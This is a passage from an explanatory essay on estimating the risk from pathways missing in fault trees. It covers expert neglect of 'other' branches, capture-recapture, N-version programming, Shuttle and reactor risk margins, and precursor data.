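| "A listed pathway" and "other" | 1 of 2 | 22% |
| Three listed pathways and "other" | 1 of 4 | 14.5% |
| Nineteen listed pathways and "other" | 1 of 20 | 8.5% |
| Three listed pathways, with "other" split into accidents, break-ins and the rest | 3 of 6 | 22% |

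The analyst believes the same thing in every row. If burglary is the only missing pathway, the right answer is burglary's 29% share, so splitting "other" brings the estimate closer to the truth. But if unlisted pathways account for 2% of escapes, splitting makes a bad estimate worse. The analyst can't tell from the layout of the tree which is the case.

Longer lists are a particular problem because experts tend to make the "other" branch smaller when an analyst adds 16 pathways to the original three, even if the experts haven't changed their minds about what is missing.

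Fox and Clemen argue that the older explanations, including availability and ambiguity, can't fully account for partition dependence. But partition dependence can't fully account for the results from the pruned car trees either. Those trees had four branches, so an equal share would have been 25%. A bias towards 25% can't lower a belief of 46.8% to 14%, so the students must have been neglecting the missing causes as well.

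### Totals and named causes in forecasts of catastrophe

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated both the total risk of a global catastrophe and the risk from particular causes. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, published by the institute, gives the median estimate of the total risk by 2100 as 20% among experts in the relevant fields and 9% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

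The superforecasters' medians for the named causes were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for pathogens and 0.05% for natural disasters such as asteroids. These add up to about 8%, while their median for the total was 9.05%. The difference is about one percentage point, or roughly an eighth of the total, but it isn't necessarily the size of their "other" branch.

The median forecasts for each cause need not add up to the median total, even when every forecaster's own numbers do. Suppose three forecasters each give 10% to a different cause and 1% to each of the other two. Each has a total of 12%, with nothing left for "other". But the median for each cause is 1%, so the medians add up to only 3%, nine points below the total. A proper test of whether forecasters allowed for other causes would subtract each forecaster's named causes from that same forecaster's total. The published medians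 show no sign that superforecasters underrated the total compared with its parts, perhaps because the tournament's questions had reminded them of the main causes.

### Do language models have the same bias?

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' probability estimates broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. For instance, when a model repeatedly estimated the probability of the same event, its answers varied most for middling probabilities and least near 0% and 100%, as some theories of human judgment predict.

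Newer results are more mixed. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. Under this law, the chance of an escape must equal the average of its chances with and without a burglary, weighted by how likely a burglary is. Two frontier models came within about 2 percentage points of this on average. Others were persistently inconsistent, but their errors had no common direction. People usually give the parts too much probability compared with the whole, so these models probably aren't just copying the human habit.

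*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures a model's incoherence by how much profit a set of bets could make from its contradictions, whatever happened. For GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about share prices, the average profit was about 0.2% of the stake. The profit was below 0.1% on 52 of 100 stock-days, but 1% or more on six.

Jev, a model built to give probabilities for decisions, has a cruder problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites a finding that Jev's answers come in steps of 0.01 and never reached zero in 2.4 million attempts, so none can have been below 1%. If Jev were used to estimate 30 negligible pathways one at a time, their probabilities would add up to at least 30%.

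None of these tests removed branches from a fault tree, so it is still unclear whether a language model would notice a missing ignition-system branch more reliably than a mechanic does.

### Asking for a number anyway

Analysts can't reliably correct for this neglect by multiplying experts' estimates for "other" by a fixed factor. The car experiments suggest a factor of two or three, because participants gave "other" only 30% to 49% of the probability it should have received. But those trees were missing branches that accounted for 38% to 53% of all failures. Tripling the "other" branch of a nearly complete tree adds risk that isn't there, and the analyst has no way of knowing how complete a tree is.

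Asking experts for a wide range instead of a single number doesn't solve this either. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20–50% of the time.

A better approach is to draw the tree in several ways, ask different people about each version, and report how far the answers differ. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, which means breaking "other" into parts instead of comparing it with a single specific pathway. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) proposes that when a language model's forecasts conflict, comparing the evidence and reasoning behind them can make them more accurate. Analysts could do the same when an expert's estimate for a whole category doesn't match their estimates for its parts.

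These remedies work best on causes that somebody could have named. The researchers knew which branches they had removed, and a mechanic would have recognised the ignition system at once as a possible cause. No one could have reminded Lord Kelvin about radioactivity when he first estimated the age of the Earth, because it had not yet been discovered.

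## Can a search for missing pathways show how many remain?

Experts who underestimate what a list leaves out may still find some of the missing pathways if they search for them. Engineers have several methods for doing this, and each pathway they find makes the tree more complete. It is harder to tell when to stop, because searchers can run out of ideas before they have found every pathway.

### Four ways to search

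In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, a team examines a system one part at a time. The team writes down what each part should do, uses a fixed list of guide words to identify possible deviations, and asks whether each deviation could happen and what would follow. In the toy laboratory, for example, the ventilation should draw air in from the corridor and push it out through a filter.

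| Guide word | Deviation | How the virus could escape |
|---|---|---|
| No | The fan stops | Air drifts out when somebody opens the door |
| Less | The filter catches only part of the virus | The exhaust carries the rest outside |
| Reverse | An electrician wires the fan backwards | Air blows into the corridor |
| As well as | Steam enters the duct as well as air | The filter gets wet and tears |

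"Less" would have been a useful word in Kansas, where the 2012 event trees had no branch for a filter that works badly.

In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst examines commands instead of parts. Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, describe safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen because nothing keeps the system within safe limits, even if no component breaks. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information they get back. For every control action, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to take it at all, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. In the laboratory, one control action is the safety officer's decision to let a worker go home. The officer could send the worker home before the test result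 arrives, or end a worker's isolation a week early, even if all the equipment works.

Early rocket accidents often came from broken parts, but Rising and Leveson think software and interactions between components are increasingly to blame. Analysts usually leave software out of fault trees because it doesn't wear out or fail at random. Rising and Leveson also cite a finding that engineers make 70–80% of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage, which is usually before anyone has drawn a fault tree. Leveson devised STPA, so she would be expected to prefer it to older methods, but the point about software is hard to dispute. Some researchers now apply STPA to AI systems.

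Hierarchical holographic modelling divides the same system in several ways, for example by equipment, by organisation, or by stage from construction to closure. At Pirbright, a division by organisation could have missed the shared drains, but one that followed the liquid waste from the sink to the treatment plant would have included them.

In anticipatory failure determination, analysts pretend that they want the disaster and ask how they would cause it with what is already in the building. They then check whether the conditions they would need exist or could arise on their own. Someone trying to get a virus out of the laboratory would think of burglary almost immediately. The approach suits deliberate attacks, which the bioterrorism event tree treated as chance events.

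These methods can produce different lists of scenarios for the same problem, as Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) acknowledge in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*. This was awkward for Kaplan and Garrick's own definition of risk, which included the list, so the paper treats every list as an approximation to a "true" set of scenarios that doesn't depend on the method. It regards the disagreement as no problem in practice. That seems right if analysts use several methods and merge the results, but a team that uses only one will presumably miss some scenarios that the others would have found.

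A structured search can also look more exhaustive than it is. A HAZOP team can apply every guide word to every part on the engineering drawings and still miss burglary, because the drawings show only equipment, such as fans and filters.

### Nuclear waste

Safety assessments for underground nuclear waste repositories may have to cover up to a million years, so analysts have thought hard about which factors to list. *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) reviewed 14 of these assessments from nine countries. Analysts usually begin with workshops where experts list the features, events and processes that could affect the repository, such as groundwater flow or the climate. Then they work out how these factors affect one another. One tool is a matrix with a row and a column for each factor. The 12 factors in the review's illustration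 give 132 ordered pairs to consider, including some that nobody would otherwise have asked about. However, the matrix doesn't include any factor that the experts failed to list.

Tosoni and colleagues distinguish completeness (including every relevant factor) from comprehensiveness (including every factor with a significant influence). Comprehensiveness is close to what the Lewis committee wanted from reactor studies, and is still hard to achieve. Repeating the workshops with new experts may lengthen the list, but many workshop methods favour consensus over diversity, and some factors may remain unknown to everyone. Tosoni and colleagues doubt that better methods can do much about such unknown factors, and would rely on accumulated experience.

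There is even less agreement about which combinations of factors to analyse. Finland's nuclear regulator suggested that the scenario methods used for the proposed repository at Olkiluoto might not be comprehensive enough. Tosoni and colleagues propose covering every scenario in which one of the repository's barriers misses a performance target. For example, the buffer around the waste canisters has to stay between −4 and 100°C and keep a density between 1,800 and 2,050 kilograms per cubic metre. Analysts can then ask what could make the buffer too hot or wash too much of it away, instead of asking what might happen in a million years.

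The *Reactor Safety Study*'s team was confident because it had reasoned backwards in the same way, from a large release to the molten fuel it required. The same weakness applies here, because a scenario can meet every target and still release radioactivity if some property of the buffer matters but has no target.

### The nuclear fail-safe reviews

The United States has twice reviewed its nuclear weapons for ways they could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The first review began under President George H. W. Bush and ended in 1992. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up the review committee, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it. Its mandate covered accidents, misinterpretation, miscalculation, terrorism, deliberate acts and an "unexpected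 technological breakthrough". The committee heard from experts outside government, used red teams and took account of dissenting views. These practices should have reduced the pull towards consensus that Tosoni and colleagues describe.

The committee approved more than 50 steps, as Andreasen (2024) recounts in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*. The best-documented step was installing electronic code locks for the missiles on American submarines, which the Navy seems to have finished in 1996 or 1997. Most of the other findings are still secret. NTI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such reviews, found little public information about the committee's other recommendations for the command system, or about its work on devices to destroy a missile after a mistaken launch.

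In its defence legislation for 2022, Congress required the Pentagon to conduct a second review in a similar way. This one also had to look for cyber risks in a system that had become very complicated. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the American nuclear command network has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but gives no findings.

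Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether these reviews found pathways missing from the published models. But even a full list of findings wouldn't show how many pathways remain. Fifty steps could mean that the committee was thorough and missed little, or that the system had so many weaknesses that any competent search would have found fifty.

### Two teams, one system

A second, separate search can help tell these possibilities apart. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Analysts can apply this method, called capture–recapture, to pathways.

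Suppose two teams examine the same laboratory without talking to each other. The first finds 20 pathways, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 15 pathways are half of the total, then

total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Between them the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different pathways, which leaves five unseen.

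With numbers this small, chance can make the estimate too high or too low. If there are 30 pathways and the teams search independently, the overlap will be between 8 and 12 about 95% of the time, which gives estimates from 25 to 38. Teams that think alike cause a more serious error, because they find the same pathways, and the extra overlap makes the estimate too low.

| Pathways on both lists | Different pathways found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
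|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 14 | 21 | 21.4 | 0.4 |

Every row could describe the same laboratory. Together, the two teams in the last row found the fewest pathways, yet they would conclude that almost none are missing.

Teams that divide up the work have the opposite problem. If one looks at equipment and the other at break-ins, their lists will barely overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of unseen pathways. Applying it to a HAZOP list and an STPA list, for example, would therefore be risky.

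### What happened in software inspections

Lists can overlap too much even if the teams have nothing in common, because some pathways are easier to find than others. Suppose the laboratory has 60 pathways, 20 obvious and 40 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team finds 20, and about 13 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 30 pathways, with three or four on neither list, when about 33 are actually missing from both.

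Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on inspections, in which several people read a document separately and note its defects. This use dates to 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). The estimates are usually too low, as the example above suggests. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, attributes this to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), found that with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough, and that the underestimates were substantial. The two teams in the example are therefore too few.

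Better formulas help somewhat. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand and colleagues recommended a model in which some defects are harder to find than others, with an estimator called the jackknife. In its simplest form, with k inspectors, this is

total = defects found + (defects found by only one inspector) × (k − 1) / k

If many defects appear on only one list, there are probably others that are on none. For the laboratory with 60 pathways, the total estimated this way is about 34 with two teams, 47 with five and 60 with ten, though the exact match at ten is partly luck.

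The other remedy is to correct the estimate using past errors. Wohlin and colleagues got better results by filtering the defects and applying an experience factor. Briand and colleagues tried to calibrate their models with the errors from earlier inspections, but found theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed. Both methods require knowing how many defects the earlier inspections missed. Software teams can learn this from later testing and use, but people who model nuclear war have no completed inspection to learn from.

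### Shared blind spots

Extra teams don't help with a pathway that all of them are bound to miss. The capture–recapture estimate of five unseen pathways assumes that the teams' misses are independent. If there are 30 pathways, the first team missed a third of them and the second missed half, so together they should have missed a sixth (1/3 × 1/2), which is five. N-version programming relies on the same assumption. Several people write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This is very reliable if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

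*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more. Twenty-three of the versions were right more than 99.9% of the time.

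But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such cases if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed. One program from California failed on 97 inputs, and one program from Virginia also failed on 94 of them. Chance alone would have produced about 0.2 such matches.

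About half of the faults involved more than one program. One shared fault arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at a chosen point is zero or 180 degrees, but several students forgot the second case. This is much like leaving a branch off a tree. Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for shared faults that could apply equally well to lists of pathways. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one person and leave the common ones. In the second case, an expert review that corrects each team's individual oversights would make the lists look more complete without adding the pathways everyone has missed.

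The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The 48 accepted programs came from several companies' models and were written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Shape of Code counted such inputs separately within each language and found 424 to 426 in each, so nearly all of them must have caused two or more programs to fail in every language. All the systems worked from the same specification, and Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to its hard or ambiguous parts. Teams of risk analysts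 also tend to start from shared documents, such as an earlier assessment of the same plant.

Combining versions still reduced failures. A single AI-written program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Merging several teams' lists should likewise produce a better list, even if their overlap is a poor guide to what is still missing.

### Planted flaws

Another way to check a search is to plant flaws in the system and see how many the searchers find. Suppose someone adds 20 flaws to a design, and the searchers, who don't know which flaws were planted, report 15 of them along with 30 genuine ones. They found 75% of the planted flaws. If they found the same share of the genuine ones, there were 30 / 0.75 = 40, and 10 remain unfound.

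Planting flaws requires only one team, and it can expose a blind spot the whole team shares if the person planting them doesn't share it. But the planted flaws have to be as hard to find as the genuine ones. Suppose the team finds 75% of the planted flaws and 30 genuine ones. If it also found 75% of the genuine flaws, there were 40 and 10 remain. If it found only 30% of them, there were 100 and 70 remain, but the team's report would be the same in both cases.

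Analysts could run this check on a fault tree by deleting some branches before a review, much as Fischhoff and colleagues did with the car that wouldn't start. The deleted branches would all be known already, so a good result would show that the reviewers notice familiar omissions. A harder test would be to give reviewers the plans of a real plant from before an accident and see whether they find the pathway that caused it. This would work only if they didn't recognise the plant. Researchers have also planted flaws in AI models for auditors to find.

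### How many pathways, or how much risk?

Even a perfect count of the missing pathways wouldn't show how dangerous they are. Knight and Leveson's programs contained 45 faults and failed 18,962 times. One program had seven of the faults and accounted for 5% of the failures. Another had only three faults but accounted for 9,656 failures, or 51%. A search that missed only those three would have found 93% of the faults, but not the ones that caused half of the failures.

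The five unseen pathways in the capture–recapture example could likewise add almost nothing to the risk, or more than the other 25 combined. In software with many users, the most dangerous defects tend to be found first because people keep running into them, but a disaster that has never happened provides no such warning. The White House did not know about the Soviet torpedoes off Cuba, and its ignorance had nothing to do with how likely the crews were to use them.

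*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (2026) estimates the risk of encountering an undiscovered defect without estimating how many remain. The idea goes back to Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. If users have run into defects 1,000 times, and 20 of the defects have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next encounter involves a new defect is about 20 / 1,000, or 2%. That 2% could come from one undiscovered defect or from hundreds. In simulations where the true risk was known, the average estimate was never below it. A sensible rule for developers is therefore to keep testing until an upper bound on the risk falls below what they are willing to tolerate.

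The rule needs a sample of events that actually happened. A list of pathways from a workshop isn't suitable, because people think of pathways for many reasons besides how likely they are. False alarms might be suitable, since NORAD's operators have investigated so many that someone with the full records could estimate how often a future alarm will have a cause that no earlier alarm had. But there has been only one nuclear war, and for a sample of one the rule gives a 1/1, or 100%, chance that the next will come by a new pathway.

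## What do past surprises say about the size of the gap?

The third way to bound the gap is to compare old risk estimates with what happened afterwards. If earlier analysts usually found about a fifth of the risk, someone with a new estimate could multiply it by five without guessing what is missing. This method requires a record of accidents and a good reason to think the new system is like the old ones.

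Benjamin and colleagues worked out multipliers of this kind for NASA from the histories of the Space Shuttle, older rockets and nuclear reactors. They treat unknown and underappreciated risks together, and use two ratios that are easy to confuse. The first is total risk divided by known risk, where known risk is what a full assessment would calculate. The second, the margin ratio, is the allowance for unknown and underappreciated risk divided by known risk. It is always one less than the first, so if total risk is five times known risk, the margin ratio is 4.

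### The Space Shuttle

Early estimates of the Shuttle's risk differed widely. In 1982, a consulting firm relied on engineering judgment and put the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later, another firm made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. NASA's first in-house assessment, in 1995, covered only some of the Shuttle's systems and gave 1 in 131.

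In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the final Shuttle PRA and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at important points in the programme. The recalculated risk for the first flight was about 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a detailed assessment would have shown if nobody had learned anything from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. They lowered the probabilities of a booster failure and of debris hitting the orbiter during the climb in Hamlin's model. Hamlin's recalculated risk was about five times their estimate just before the 25th Shuttle flight, Challenger's last, and about three times their estimate before the 87th.

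The factor of five comes from a comparison with an assessment that nobody made. The lowered probabilities date from after NASA had fixed the boosters and reduced the foam problem, and they stand in for what engineers would have calculated in 1986. The gap varies widely when measured against the estimates people did make. A risk of 1 in 12 is about three times the 1983 estimate, and between 80 and 800 times the one from 1982.

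The retrospective figure may also be too high. If the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster was only 12%. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), citing Florida Today, describes an earlier version of the analysis that put the risk at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Those risks would make the run of successes even less likely, at about 7%. Neither probability is low enough to rule the analysis out, but hindsight could easily have inflated its risk estimates.

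The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, told the newspaper that there was no way to know the real risk at the time. The 1983 estimate suggests that people could have come fairly close by looking at other rockets. Richard Feynman's appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes a similar calculation by a range safety officer, who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. The Shuttle had two solid boosters, which makes the risk about 1 in 13 per launch at that rate. The close match with Hamlin's figure is partly luck. The 121 failures include some from the first few flights of new rockets, when engineers were still finding design errors, as the appendix notes, although the Shuttle was also a new rocket.

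### Older rockets

Benjamin and colleagues also looked at 19 families of launch vehicles that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among those with at least five launches on record, 21 of the first 75 launches failed, or 28%. Of all 3,665 launches by the 19 families, 7% failed, a quarter of the early rate.

Some of that improvement came from reducing known risks rather than eliminating surprises. Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate the two effects for three rocket families. They estimated that the initial total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers had developed in a hurry early in the Cold War, and about three times the known risk for the American Atlas. For Delta, total and known risk were roughly equal, because Delta was based on an earlier rocket, Thor, whose five failures in its first ten launches had already revealed most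 of the surprises.

These ratios are less reliable than they look because most of the programmes never had a PRA. The "known" risk is in effect estimated by extending the slow improvement late in a rocket's career back to its first flight, and any risk above that line counts as unknown or underappreciated. A fault that engineers knew about but hadn't yet fixed would therefore count as a surprise. The initial failure rate is also uncertain. Benjamin and colleagues based it on the number of launches it took to reach ten failures (19 for Atlas), and they acknowledge that other methods give significantly higher or lower rates from the same data.

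Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* gives a simpler reason why new rockets fail more often than predicted. A PRA typically models a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many of the early problems. If so, part of the gap comes from applying an estimate for the hundredth flight to the first. Analysts can correct for this using launch records, without identifying new failure pathways.

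Data on other machines give similar ratios, but with an extra assumption. In early records of hydro-mechanical equipment, initial failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate, and in records of American army equipment they were up to 6 times. Benjamin and colleagues halve both figures to allow for better technology, which gives ratios of up to 6 and 3. They base the halving on the Shuttle, whose known risks fell by about half.

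### Three reactor accidents

The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the forecast rate.

Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the study's figure had been right for every reactor in the world, the expected number would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. The usual 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be from slightly below the forecast to nearly 12 times as high.

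The ratio also depends on how accidents are counted. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, but Benjamin and colleagues treat this as one accident because it had one initiating event. Counting each reactor separately would raise the ratio from 4 to almost 7. On the other hand, the study covered American plants and never modelled Chernobyl's Soviet design. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the ratio was nearer 10 at first, because Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. But a period that ends around the time of an accident tends to make the rate look high.

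Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk. This leaves one accident from known causes in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's forecast and makes it look as though the analysts were right about everything they included. The classification is debatable, because an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident and the study had concluded that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima underappreciated, but reply that a single accident can't rule out that it was just an extremely rare event. They are right, but a single accident can't establish that it was one either. Counting Fukushima as underappreciated would leave no accidents from known causes and make the agreement with the study much less impressive.

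The risk of an accident like Three Mile Island was probably underappreciated rather than unknown. Benjamin and colleagues blame poor control-room instruments, which the study hadn't considered as a possible cause of losing emergency cooling. However, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes 2005) lists an incident 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a pressure relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. At Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators didn't realise it.

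The comparison between the three accidents and the forecast is the same however these disputes are resolved, but the disputes do affect how much of the difference a search for new pathways could have removed.

### From ratios to a table

Benjamin and colleagues turned these histories into guidelines for systems that have not yet operated.

| Margin ratio | Total ÷ known risk | Conditions | Main basis |
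|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle and the three rocket families after 125 flights |
| About 1 | 2 | New system, mild time pressure at most, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | 3 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least as important as safety, fairly hierarchical management, new technology | Atlas, first 75 flights |
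| About 2 | 3 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety comes first and management is inclusive | Shuttle, if the improvements made after Columbia had been there from the start |
| About 4 | 5 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, with some support from reactors and human error |
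| Up to 9 | Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management, technology well beyond past experience | Soyuz and Molniya, first 75 flights |

They consider a margin ratio of 4 typical for a complex system with little or no operating experience. For example, if NASA will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew, the calculated risk must be no higher than 1 in 500. NASA (2014) included such margins in its *System Safety Handbook*, and its independent safety panel asked for a "healthy margin" between calculated risk and the minimum acceptable level of safety.

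The table looks more precise than its evidence justifies. It cites Delta for a margin ratio of about 1, but elsewhere the paper gives Delta roughly equal total and known risks, which would make the ratio zero. The second row for a ratio of 2 depends on a Shuttle that never flew. Most of the other rows are based on one programme each, and those programmes differed in several ways, so nobody can tell how much of Soyuz's larger ratio came from haste and how much from management or new technology.

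Some independent evidence supports the conditions. *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020) examined eight mishaps from programmes including Apollo, Soyuz and the Shuttle. Weak schedule controls, poor organisational safety culture and failure to learn from earlier incidents were among the nine most common problems. But the study covered only mishaps, and programmes that went well may have had tight schedules too.

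Benjamin and colleagues multiply the known risk, instead of adding a fixed amount to it, because they think known and unknown risk tend to fall together. A precaution against one listed pathway can also protect against others that nobody has listed. After the Columbia accident, for instance, NASA began to photograph the orbiter in space to look for foam damage, and the same pictures could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids.

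The drawback is that an optimistic assessment gets a small margin. The two assessments of the Kansas animal-disease laboratory put the yearly risk of an escape at 2.4% and 0.002%. A margin ratio of 4 raises these to 12% and 0.01%. The ratio between them is unchanged, and the second gets the smaller allowance even though the reviewers had little confidence in it. Benjamin and colleagues guard against this by limiting the table to full assessments whose results are in line with those of similar, long-running systems. The table doesn't apply to an assessment that deliberately leaves out potentially important risks.

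### Would it fit the toy laboratory?

The toy tree gives a 1% chance of an escape each year. A margin ratio of 4 adds 4 percentage points, for a total of 5%. The true figure, including burglary, is 1.4%, so the right margin ratio would have been 0.4.

The laboratory's own history is a better guide here than the Shuttle's. Even someone who knew nothing about burglary could have used it to find that 5% was too high. The laboratory has run for 80 years without an escape, and at 5% a year the chance of that is less than 2%. With a margin ratio of 2, which gives a total of 3% a year, the chance would be 9%.

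A new laboratory would have no such record, so borrowing a ratio might be reasonable there. Knowing that the laboratory had new equipment, a rushed schedule and managers who put cost first would help, but old risk assessments of similar laboratories and a reliable count of their escapes would help more. The ratio might also depend on how carefully the analysts worked. The toy tree lists only three pathways, which is hardly a full assessment, so under the table's conditions no row applies to it.

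The gap is even harder to estimate for nuclear war, because there are no outcomes to compare with the forecasts. Multiplying Hellman's figure by five would also make little sense, because the figure covers only a Cuban-type crisis and was never a full assessment.

### Do surprises run out?

The zero in the first row of the table assumes that a system eventually runs out of surprises. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of a new rocket roughly halves after 40 flights, and give the same rate of decline for Soyuz, Atlas, Delta and the Shuttle:

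risk after n flights = initial risk × e^(−0.018n)

At that rate, about a tenth of the initial risk remains after 125 flights. The rate comes from a fit to only the early period, when unknown and underappreciated risks were much larger than known ones.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps, so a smooth curve is misleading. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. But the total risk rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank, because more debris began to hit the orbiter.

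The decline depends on engineers surviving each failure, working out what caused it, fixing it and flying again. They would learn very little from forty flights of a vehicle if nobody investigated its faults. Laboratories can learn this way from small leaks, and military commands can learn from false alarms, but no one can count on having the chance to do so after a full-scale nuclear war.

### Surprises that stop short of an accident

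Reactors have produced far more near misses than accidents. The NRC began collecting records of these near misses in 1979, prompted by the Lewis committee's report. It calls them precursors, meaning events or faults that gave a reactor at least a one in a million chance of core damage. Precursors can be used to measure a surprise rate, which is how often events follow a pathway that no earlier list contained.

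Reyes reports that 43 of the 163 precursors from 1993 to 2004 (about 26%) involved a starting event or a type of failure that the plant's own risk assessment had not explicitly modelled. The number of separate surprises is smaller, because ten of the 43 involved cracks in the nozzles around the control rods, each at a different reactor, and several more involved leaks or breaks in high-energy pipes.

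The unmodelled precursors contributed much more than 26% of the risk. Reyes attributes 47% of the average risk from all precursors to four of them, two at Point Beach in Wisconsin and two at D.C. Cook in Michigan, and all four are on the list of unmodelled precursors. Another 27% came from three serious incidents, two of which are also on the list. Going by the probabilities Reyes gives for the three, those two contributed about 22% of the total risk. Unmodelled pathways therefore made up at least 69% of the risk, so the total was at least three times the modelled part and the margin ratio was at least 2.

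This is rough, but useful because it doesn't depend on rockets or on classifying Fukushima. One of the largest contributors was a flaw at Point Beach. Certain valves would close if the plant lost its compressed air, which could have wrecked all the auxiliary feedwater pumps at once. One backup method for cooling the reactor depended on the same air supply. The flaw had been there since the plant was built, about 30 years before anyone found it.

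There are two reasons to be cautious about the 69%. First, a pathway missing from one plant's assessment may have been familiar to engineers elsewhere. Second, when Reyes adds up the risk from all precursors, the average is within a factor of ten of existing estimates of how often cores would be damaged. The method can count some risks twice and leaves out others, such as many fires and floods. An existing estimate three times too low would pass this check, but one a hundred times too low probably wouldn't.

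More recent figures are reassuring, but they come from an easier test than the one Reyes used. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, and reports no new ways for components to fail. If none of the 74 involved one, the rate of such surprises is probably below 3/74, or 4%. The test is easier because it covers only new types of component failure. A valve that closes when it loses air is not a new type, but the Point Beach assessment had missed what would happen next.

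### How often is the next cause new?

Often there is no earlier list of causes to compare incidents with. The Good–Turing estimate requires only the incident records. If a group of laboratories has recorded 200 incidents, and 12 of them have causes that each appear only once in the records, the chance that the next incident will have a new cause is about 12/200, or 6%.

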